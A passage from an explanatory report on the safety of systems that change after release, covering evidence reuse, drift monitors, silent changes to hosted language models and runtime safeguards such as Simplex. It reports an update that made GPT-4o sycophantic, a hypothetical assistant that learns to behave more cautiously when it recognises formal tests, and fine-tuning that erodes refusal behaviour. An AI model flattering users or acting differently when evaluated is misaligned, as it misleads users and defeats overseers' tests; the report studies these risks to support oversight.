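| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | yes |
| 10% | always fails | 1 in 10,000 | yes |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 | no |
| 10% | never fails | just over 1 in 1,000 | no |

After the car has passed 200 summer scenarios and had no winter tests, confidence in the claim is 83%. One successful winter scenario lowers it to 81%, because it rules out the possibility that the car always fails in winter, which had counted in favour of the claim. A thousand successes raise confidence to 85%, but 10,000 lower it to 76%, and 100,000 bring it almost to zero. By then, the best explanation for the winter record is a car that never fails in winter, and that car is unsafe in summer.

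*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) had already reported both effects, the early dip and the late collapse, under the same kind of beliefs. It traces them to the wording of the third belief, that the new situation is probably no worse. This wording allows the new situation to be much worse precisely when the old one was excellent. The paper therefore proposes a stronger belief, unconditional improvement, which says that whatever the true failure rate was before the change, there is a probability φ that the rate afterwards is no higher. The last row of the table violates this condition, because a car that never fails in winter would be certain to get worse.

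Under unconditional improvement, more good evidence always helps, but only up to a limit. With an endless failure-free record from before the change, the guaranteed confidence after it is

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − r)^n]

where n is the number of failure-free demands since the change, r is the failure rate in the claim and ε is the stricter rate that the assessor hopes for. When n is zero, this reduces to φ. In other words, a perfect record of any length guarantees no more confidence in the changed system than the assessor has in the change itself.

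With the numbers from the car and φ = 90%, reaching 99% confidence takes about 2,660 failure-free summer scenarios. An assessor with no winter record, and only the 80% belief about summer, would need about 3,560. So even an infinite winter record saves only about a quarter of the new testing. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also found that evidence from before a change contributes most while experience after it is still scarce.

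#### Which updates count as improvements?

A claim of unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when engineers add an independent safety monitor to a system and change nothing else. As Salako and colleagues explain, the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one also failed, so its failure probability cannot be higher. A small doubt remains because additions occasionally do harm. Repairing a known fault supports a similar claim, but with more doubt, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

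Knowing that a new version was built by a better method supports only the weaker belief. Versions built that way are better on average, but this one might be an exception, or the old one might have been unusually good.

Retraining a neural network seems to belong mostly with the weaker cases. Engineers may retrain it to fix a particular failure, but retraining can alter every weight and so change the response to any input, including inputs that the old version handled correctly. Better training data is a reason to expect fewer failures overall, but not to assume that the new version's failures will be a subset of the old version's. It also matters whether there is reason to expect the change to be an improvement. There is none when a car goes from summer to winter conditions, and when drift goes unnoticed, nobody has made any argument about its effects.

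### Risk just after a release

Even a careful argument for an update may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for what that doubt costs. If a safety claim of q_L is true with probability p_L, and the failure probability could be as high as q_H when the claim is false, the chance of an accident on the next demand is at most

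p_L · q_L + (1 − p_L) · q_H

For a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence and a q_H of 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change the risk, while halving the 1% doubt would halve it.

Accident-free operation gradually lowers the bound. Starting from 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. A car that needs its automatic brake 50 times a year would take 20 years to reach that number, and a fleet of 20 identical cars would take one year. Bishop and colleagues discuss new systems in general, but their reasoning also applies to updates if each release is partly a new system. With frequent releases, the system is in its early period most of the time, and the risk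 in that period depends on how much one trusts the argument.

One response is to keep that period short. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) analyses staged roll-outs, in which a few vehicles operate first and their safe record justifies adding more. This works only if all copies of the system are the same, so it cannot be used for controller D.

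### What the old record must contain

Whether an old record can be reused also depends on what it contains. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They ask how an assessor's confidence changes if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

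The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after just one. In the paper's example, the development target is about one error in ten billion decisions, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets it, and the monitor makes one error after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows only that there was an error needs about a thousandth as many.

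An assessor who knows less about the failures should not end up with more confidence in the monitor. The calculation for the uninformed assessor is conservative about the monitor's failure rate but doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. A worst-case assessor might believe that an accurate monitor would almost never raise a false alarm, in which case one false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor isn't accurate. If the assessor can't set a lower limit on the probability of each kind of error, a single failure permanently destroys confidence in the monitor. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures into false alarms and misses, and using the lowest result.

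Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment, so their figures don't directly show how much evidence survives a change. But recording the type of each failure is useful after a change too. Suppose an update lowers a braking threshold, which prevents some needless stops and causes some missed ones. A log of 40 "failures" under the old threshold is little help in assessing the new one unless it separates them into, say, 38 needless stops and 2 missed ones. Engineers can then see that the update reduces a nuisance but increases a danger. Salako and Muhammad's sample log also tags each decision with the software version and driving conditions, which anyone would need to reweight old results for a foggier year.

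Recorded inputs may stay useful longer than recorded results, since engineers can run a new version on them. This works only until the new version would have acted differently from the car in the recording. After that point, engineers have to simulate what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad point out the same problem with interventions. If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary.

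### A tested update that OpenAI withdrew

The statistics above assume that tests measure the failure that matters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an account in May, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

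OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation and trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

The likely cause of the sycophancy was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The released model did not learn online, but users' reactions had still shaped it. Regression tests mostly cover past failures, and earlier versions had been approved without a sycophancy test, so rerunning the old tests after the change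 did not help.

OpenAI could at least withdraw the new version easily, because it still had the previous one. A system that changes a little with every use can be restored to an earlier state only if someone saves copies along the way.

### When the system changes itself

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that online learning would undermine evaluation altogether. Developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so people use the same model that evaluators tested, at least until the next version. If the weights change with use, an evaluation describes a model that no longer exists, and it becomes less valid with every interaction.

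The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. After six months of talking to security researchers, it may have much more knowledge of how to attack software than it had when evaluators measured that ability. It may also refuse less. Most people who object to a refusal have honest reasons, so a model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to comply when users object. It might also learn to recognise formal tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them. Continuous testing would not necessarily help, because CodeBot would learn from the tests too.

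No measurements support these scenarios, though the GPT-4o episode makes the one about refusals easier to believe. According to the post, continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale in January 2026 and was, at a guess, still fairly far off.

The line between frozen and learning products is less sharp than the post suggests. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, said in September 2025 that it was retraining its code-suggestion model on users' acceptances and rejections and releasing new versions throughout the day. Each version is frozen while in use, so this is strictly a series of updates, but a week-long evaluation would be out of date long before it finished.

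The post also sets memory aside because a developer can delete a stored document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. That is a good reason to worry more about repairing weights, but it doesn't show that evaluations of frozen models stay valid. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, stored notes made agents much less safe without changing any weight.

#### The X-15 accident

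The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to have much effect. The third aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain (how strongly the controls responded to a given motion). The controller kept raising the gain until it detected the start of a small oscillation, then lowered it. On 15 November 1967, after more than 60 flights with this system, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

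The accident began with an electrical disturbance from an on-board experiment, not with adaptation. The disturbance degraded the controls and distracted Adams. The aircraft's heading drifted, and Adams apparently misread an instrument and steered further off course. The plane re-entered the atmosphere sideways and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The accident board attributed the accident mainly to the heading error and to the pilot's distraction, misreading and possible vertigo.

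Adams got out of the spin at about 36 kilometres and, according to NASA's history of the flight, then had a good chance of recovering and landing. But the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation, which stopped it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The controls kept overreacting, the pitching grew more violent, and the aircraft broke up at about 20 kilometres.

So the controller failed by not adapting when it needed to, which is almost the opposite of drifting away from what engineers had tested. It adjusted the gain by the same rule as on every earlier flight, but none of those flights had included a spin. A long record of an adaptive system shows how it adjusts in normal use, but is much weaker evidence of what it will do in an emergency.

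### Forgetting safety training

When a neural network learns something new, it can overwrite what it learned before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this to safety, noting that a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training and is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, and that nothing protects it when those weights change.

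Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, provides direct evidence for this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary collection of harmless instructions and answers, without trying to make it less safe. The share of harmful test requests it complied with rose from about 5% to about 30%.

Some harmless training examples seem to weaken a model's safety behaviour much more than others. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), Zihan Guan and colleagues searched ordinary training sets for examples with an unusually strong influence on the model. Fine-tuning on only 100 of these severely weakened safety behaviour, and the effect carried over to other models among the seven they tested. Because the examples were harmless, a filter for harmful content would not be expected to remove them.

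Guan and colleagues chose their examples to do damage, so their result shows what harmless-looking data can do in the worst case, not what typical user conversations would do. Both experiments also trained the model in one go, whereas a system that learns online could mix safety training examples in with the new data. But a company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about insurance cannot rely on the original developer's safety tests, even if every example it used was about insurance.

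## How can a monitor tell that behaviour has changed?

A run-time monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when a condition fails. It has to infer changes in the system or its environment from what it can observe, because nobody announces that the fog has thickened or that controller D has moved its own threshold, and a provider may alter a language model without telling the company that rents it.

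Inputs are the easiest to monitor. They can show that a camera now sees more fog, but not whether the detector copes with it. Outputs can show that a car brakes half as often as it used to, which is worrying in a city but normal on an empty motorway. The operator cares about errors, but someone has to establish the right answer before errors can be identified. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that for a medical diagnosis or a credit score, the right answer is known only later. A network's internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer, are available immediately, but a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

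### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose the right answers do arrive promptly. A system fails on 1% of demands, and its operator wants to know soon if the rate rises to 3%. The average failure rate over all demands is a poor guide because it changes slowly. After 10,000 demands at 1%, it takes another 10,000 at 3% to bring the average up to 2%.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, reacts much faster. It gives each demand a score, the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 3% than at 1%. An error is three times as likely, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.099. A success is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.020. The running sum never goes below zero, so a long good record cannot build up credit that would hide later errors:

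S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + score(t))

At an error rate of 1%, the average score is −0.0092, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 3%, the average is 0.0132, so the sum climbs. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches ln 1000 (about 6.91), this takes about 525 demands, about 16 of them errors.

The threshold also limits how often the alarm sounds for no reason. Write LR for the likelihood ratio of one demand, which is 3 for an error and 0.97/0.99 for a success, and consider a related statistic, R:

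R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × LR(t)

R, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, expands to a sum with one term for every demand at which the change might have begun. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the largest of those terms, exp(S), has reached 1,000, so R has too. While the error rate is still 1%, LR averages 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so R grows by 1 per demand on average. The average wait until R reaches 1,000 is therefore at least 1,000 demands, and CUSUM's is at least as long. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound on R for a much wider class of monitors. The bound is very loose in this example, where the real average is over 100,000 demands.

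Raising the threshold from ln 1000 to ln 1,000,000 doubles the detection delay to about 1,050 demands but multiplies the guaranteed gap between false alarms by a thousand. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do appreciably better when the required gap is long. His result assumes that the operator knows the error rates before and after the change. A test tuned for a rise to 3% takes much longer to detect a rise to 1.5%, because its sum climbs on average only when the rate exceeds about 1.8%.

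### Rare catastrophes

Sixteen errors are acceptable if they are needless stops, but not if they are fatal crashes. Making the errors rarer doesn't help. When errors are rare and their rate rises by a factor r, the expected number of errors before an alarm at ln 1000 is roughly

ln 1000 / (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

The number of errors a CUSUM test needs to detect a rise in the error rate depends only on how many times higher the rate becomes. It is 16 for a threefold rise, five for a tenfold rise and about two for a hundredfold rise. If a fleet of self-driving cars matched the human rate of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles and then became three times as dangerous, a CUSUM test on deaths would need nearly 500 million miles and 16 deaths to detect the change.

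A monitor that counts errors can therefore guard against harms that are individually tolerable and limit how long a more serious problem continues, but it cannot prevent the first catastrophe. To do that, it needs to track a precursor, an event that becomes more frequent before the accident and is common enough to count. Near misses, emergency stops and disagreements between two sensors are obvious candidates. If one drive in a hundred includes a near miss and the rate triples, CUSUM detects the change after about 525 drives, possibly before anyone has been hurt.

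Monitoring precursors such as near misses works only if the precursor and the accident have a common cause. If a car's detector fails to recognise one unusual kind of lorry, there may be no near misses at all, since the car never reacts to the lorry.

### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, which is a problem if an alarm means taking a product off the market. Repeating an ordinary statistical test is worse. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a fresh batch of data every day, has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days.

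A monitor can instead test for change by betting. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the error rate has risen. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. These are the likelihood ratios from CUSUM. They average 1 as long as the true error rate is 1%, so the bet is fair and the gambler's wealth is what statisticians call a martingale.

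A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has a probability of at most a of reaching 1/a dollars, however long they play. This result, Ville's inequality, holds because fair bets cannot raise average wealth above the starting dollar. If more than a fraction a of gamblers reached 1/a dollars and stopped there, their money alone would push the average above one dollar. An operator who sounds the alarm at $1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if they check the total after every demand.

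The stronger guarantee slows detection. This gambler has no reset at zero, so 10,000 demands at 1% shrink the dollar to about e^−92. If the rate then rises to 3%, the gambler needs about 7,500 demands to reach $1,000, compared with CUSUM's 525. A better strategy bets little or nothing while the system is doing well. It can use anything in the past record to size the next bet, as long as it does so before the result is known.

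### Betting against a learned safety certificate

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of a machine a risk score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average it does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a machine that starts with a score of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region, by Ville's inequality. When engineers learn B from data, however, the score may rise on average in situations that the data did not cover.

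Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, built a monitor that bets on B rising:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t) × [B(t+1) − B(t)])

M is the gambler's wealth and λ is the size of the bet. If B rises from 0.20 to 0.23 and λ is 4, wealth grows by 12%. The monitor sets λ from recent changes in B, increasing it after a steady rise, setting it to zero after a fall, and capping it so that M cannot become negative. If the certificate still holds, M reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

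The monitor was first tested in simulation. With a valid certificate and α at 5%, it raised a false alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any of 1,000 starting states. With an invalid certificate for another system, 42.9% of a million runs left the safe region, and stopping each run at the alarm cut this to 22.7%.

The more realistic test used a robot arm controlled by a learned policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating every movement command by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and counted how often the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the alarm sounded, the arm locked its joints. The threshold could change during each run of up to 300 steps.

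| Threshold for the alarm | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Starts at 546, falls to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Always 10 | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Starts at 3.7, rises to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 |

The table shows how much safety an operator can gain by tolerating more false alarms. Even at the lowest threshold, the monitor raised no alarm in any run without a fault.

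In one run, the alarm sounded at step 154, and the arm would otherwise have left the workspace at step 206. B served as a precursor there because it rose well before the exit. In many of the runs that the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, too soon for the evidence to build up. Even a good precursor cannot give warning of a failure that develops faster than the test can respond.

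An alarm from this monitor means the certificate is probably wrong, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In another simulation, added noise made the certificate invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of the million runs left the safe region.

### Conformal prediction under drift

The same difficulty arises when the surroundings change harmlessly. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change but the task becomes easier. An influx of very old patients, a group the training data hardly covered, would be dangerous.

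Their monitor builds on conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's single answer into a range that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method measures how far off the model was on a set of past cases, the calibration set, and makes the range wide enough to have contained the true answer in 90% of them. The 90% guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, so it can fail when there is drift.

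A monitor can use the same comparison to detect drift. For each new case, let p be the share of cases, counting the new one, on which the model was at least as far off as on the new one. Without drift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a gambler bets on large errors and multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. Without drift, this factor averages 1. A case with an unusually large error, where p = 0.02, multiplies wealth by 1.48, and an easy case, where p = 0.9, multiplies it by 0.6.

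This gambler would also win money from the harmless influx of young patients. Any lasting change makes some values of p more common than others, and the full strategy can bet in either direction. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the calibration set. If young adults become twice as common, each young adult in the set counts double relative to the rest. The monitor raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual after the reweighting. A second gambler watches only the inputs, which helps to find the cause. If the main alarm sounds but the inputs look normal, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

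In tests on medical spending survey data, a harmless shift set off the ordinary version but not the reweighted one. When the relation itself changed, the reweighted version needed 116 cases on average to detect it, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's 2022 method, which tests the error rate directly, needed 537. Both limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The choice of guarantee can evidently matter more than the choice of test, because the advantage mostly disappeared when the methods only had to keep false alarms 20,000 cases apart on average. The delays were then 102 and 111 cases, and on bicycle hire data the older method was marginally faster.

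Another approach lets the width of the range follow the drift. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the target miss rate for the next case is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

where miss(t) is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers the target by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.05. Over 10,000 cases, the actual miss rate must end up between about 8% and 12%, whatever the drift. That is an impressive guarantee, but it covers only the long-run average. The ranges can miss many times in a row just after a sudden change, when accuracy may matter most, and can later become too wide to be useful. The method also needs the true answer after every case.

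### Detecting harm without the right answers

No monitor can detect every harmful change without access to some correct answers. Suppose a new microbe makes sepsis more common among patients whose records look the same as before. The model's inputs, outputs and internal signals would all stay the same, so a monitor that used only these would miss the change.

A monitor without the correct answers therefore has to assume something about how errors relate to the data it has. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict where the first one will make large errors. The second model's predictions need not be accurate, as long as it usually ranks cases with large errors above cases with small ones. The monitor flags cases with high predicted error and raises an alarm when flags become significantly more common than they were on the labelled calibration data. This method is valid if drift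 does not increase the share of cases that the monitor flags even though the first model handles them well.

In thousands of artificial shifts across four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. To test real drift, the researchers trained models on US census data from individual states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and later years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, with 2% false alarms.

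A few right answers remove the need for the assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model supply answers for the unlabelled cases, then correct its bias with the labelled ones. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

error rate by the second model's answers, on unlabelled cases
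+ true error rate, on labelled cases
− error rate by the second model's answers, on labelled cases

If the second model's answers imply an error rate of 8%, but they understate the rate by 3 points on cases where the truth is known, the corrected estimate is 11%. This estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the second model is, though an inaccurate model makes the estimate noisier.

The main test added increasing amounts of noise to images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor that used both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at step 800. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. In a similar test on a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors that used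 labels raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively.

So the unlabelled data shortened the delay by between an eighth and a fifth, a useful but modest improvement. The settings allowed a false alarm in up to a quarter of runs, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The delays are partly due to the method tracking the average error since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change, as in the example before CUSUM.

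### Silent changes in hosted language models

Many companies use a language model that runs on somebody else's servers, and they can only send it text and read the reply. Providers sometimes change a model's instructions, or compress the model to save money, without telling customers. Three times in 2025, rogue employees or a faulty update changed the instructions of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Software faults at Anthropic that year affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

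A customer can test for such changes by comparing two sets of replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each. Their test counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position, and checks whether replies from the same source match more often than replies from different sources. In simulations, it detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77%. The researchers then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

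That is cheap for a single audit but expensive for hourly checks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test, which sends only the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate, so the test compares averages over several requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The researchers monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine changes among 14 models, or 2.2 per model per year. Only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter reveal these probabilities, which limits where the test can be used.

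Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this by using near-ties between tokens, which also let a rounding error change an answer. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. But a prompt with two nearly tied tokens produces a mixture, and even a very small change to the model can shift the mixture towards one of them. They find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those with differing replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services, and the test costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests that use only the replies.

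These tests are sensitive enough to react to a new processor or a software upgrade. They can't show whether the new behaviour is better or worse, so an alarm is mainly a reason to rerun the safety tests.

### When some change is wanted

Even a genuine change may be no cause for concern in a system that learns in operation. Controller D is supposed to adjust its threshold. A monitor that compares D's braking with that of the factory version will raise an alarm after a few dozen adjustments, whether or not the drivers are safer. A more useful monitor would compare the rate of late stops with the rate that assessors accepted.

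Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, apply this idea to image classifiers that keep adjusting their parameters to new, unlabelled images. Their monitor raises an alarm when

average error of the adapting model so far > error of the original model in its original conditions + tolerance

The model may change in any way as long as its error rate stays within the tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of the tests. The monitor lacks the correct answers, so it estimates errors from the model's confidence. This is risky because some of these learning methods make a model more confident over time, whether or not its accuracy justifies it. After every update, the monitor therefore checks the new model on 1,000 stored images with known answers and recalibrates the threshold for low confidence.

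The alarm sounded within 25 steps under severe image noise for every learning method in the main comparison. It stayed silent when conditions did not change, and on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues then made one model learn so fast that it assigned every image to the same class. The monitor detected this failure too, even though it relied on the failing model's confidence. They warn that the delays may still be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and that nobody can verify the link between confidence and error without labelled data from the new conditions.

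The comparison with the *original* model is important because a moving baseline can shift with slow drift and hide it. Suppose a system handles 10,000 demands a month and its error rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month. Each month has about ten more errors than the last. That increase is less than one standard deviation of the month-to-month difference, so a monitor that compares consecutive months will probably never detect it, even though the error rate triples in 20 months. A CUSUM test that keeps 1% as its baseline would probably raise an alarm by the ninth month, when the rate reaches 1.9%.

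Ullrich and colleagues' stability criterion has the same weakness as the monthly comparison, and a conformal monitor can develop it too. Prinster and colleagues mention that the calibration set can stay fixed or grow to include recent cases. If it grows, errors that would once have looked unusual gradually come to look normal.

Operators can also move the baseline themselves. If they reset it after each approved update and let the error rate rise by one percentage point each time, ten updates can take the error rate from 1% to 11% without an alarm. To prevent this, they have to compare every version's error rate with the figure in the original safety case, and treat any increase in that figure as a change to the safety case.

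## Can a fixed safeguard limit whatever the learned component does?

A monitor raises an alarm after behaviour has changed, which may be after someone has been hurt. A gate acts earlier, by checking each action the learned component proposes and admitting or rejecting it. If the gate rejects an action, a simpler fallback behaviour that engineers have assured separately takes over. If the gate and the fallback are good enough, engineers can base the safety case on them without assuming anything about the learned component, which can then be random, have a long memory or retrain every night.

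A fixed safeguard is attractive because engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path, with a buffer, would meet the terrain, regardless of why the pilot is diving.

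### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade a controller safely while it is running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
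3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Admitted actions and the fallback both keep the system inside this region, so a system that starts there never leaves, whatever the main controller outputs.

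Suppose a car drives at 20 metres a second towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. In that time the car would travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres a second, from which it would need 25.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore admits the proposal only if the lorry is at least 27.5 metres away. Controller A's fixed threshold of 11 metres would be enough only at speeds up to 48 km/h.

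Designers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback at every step, as Auto GCAS does. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation suits complex systems better but becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a precomputed region to monitor a neural network that balanced a pendulum upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of a cautious estimate of the region. The fallback took over at 1 and handed control back at 0.1, a gap that prevented rapid switching. In one run, a push sent the pendulum towards instability under the network's control, and the fallback brought it back. The monitor checked only the current state and did not make the prediction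 in step 2. Nesti and colleagues never saw this cause a failure, but they say designers should allow for the possibility.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. The paper's version returns control to the network and also retrains it to propose fewer unsafe actions.

Nesti and colleagues also built a wheeled rover that measured distances with a laser scanner. As an obstacle came closer, the safeguard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safeguard issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. The rover still completed its course when a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands.

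However, the rover's safeguard depended partly on the network. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. The researchers made these zones smaller, partly because the network could never command more than 1 metre a second. The simulated attack removed that limit. The rover got through at up to 2 metres a second, but this doesn't show that the side zones would be large enough at its top speed of about 3 metres a second.

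### Where a fallback can lead

A fallback has to end in a condition the system can maintain indefinitely. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The fallback can be a neural network, as long as the gate checks each recovery path before the system relies on it. If the network fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

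Simple fallbacks are easier to verify and trust. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre, which is to roll level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, so the designers aimed for it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. They based that figure on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable.

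Auto GCAS must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In those conditions, its only manoeuvre could be dangerous. Other tasks may have no safe fallback. A surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through a cut, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway to avoid a lorry ahead could be hit from behind.

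Fallbacks for different hazards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical threat first, so an aircraft might leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. They also note that a safeguard adds parts that can fail and software that can be attacked, and they advise against using one if a simple controller can do the whole job.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

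In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so it may have to try a dangerous action to discover the danger. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, prevent this by computing a shield before learning starts. The shield blocks dangerous actions.

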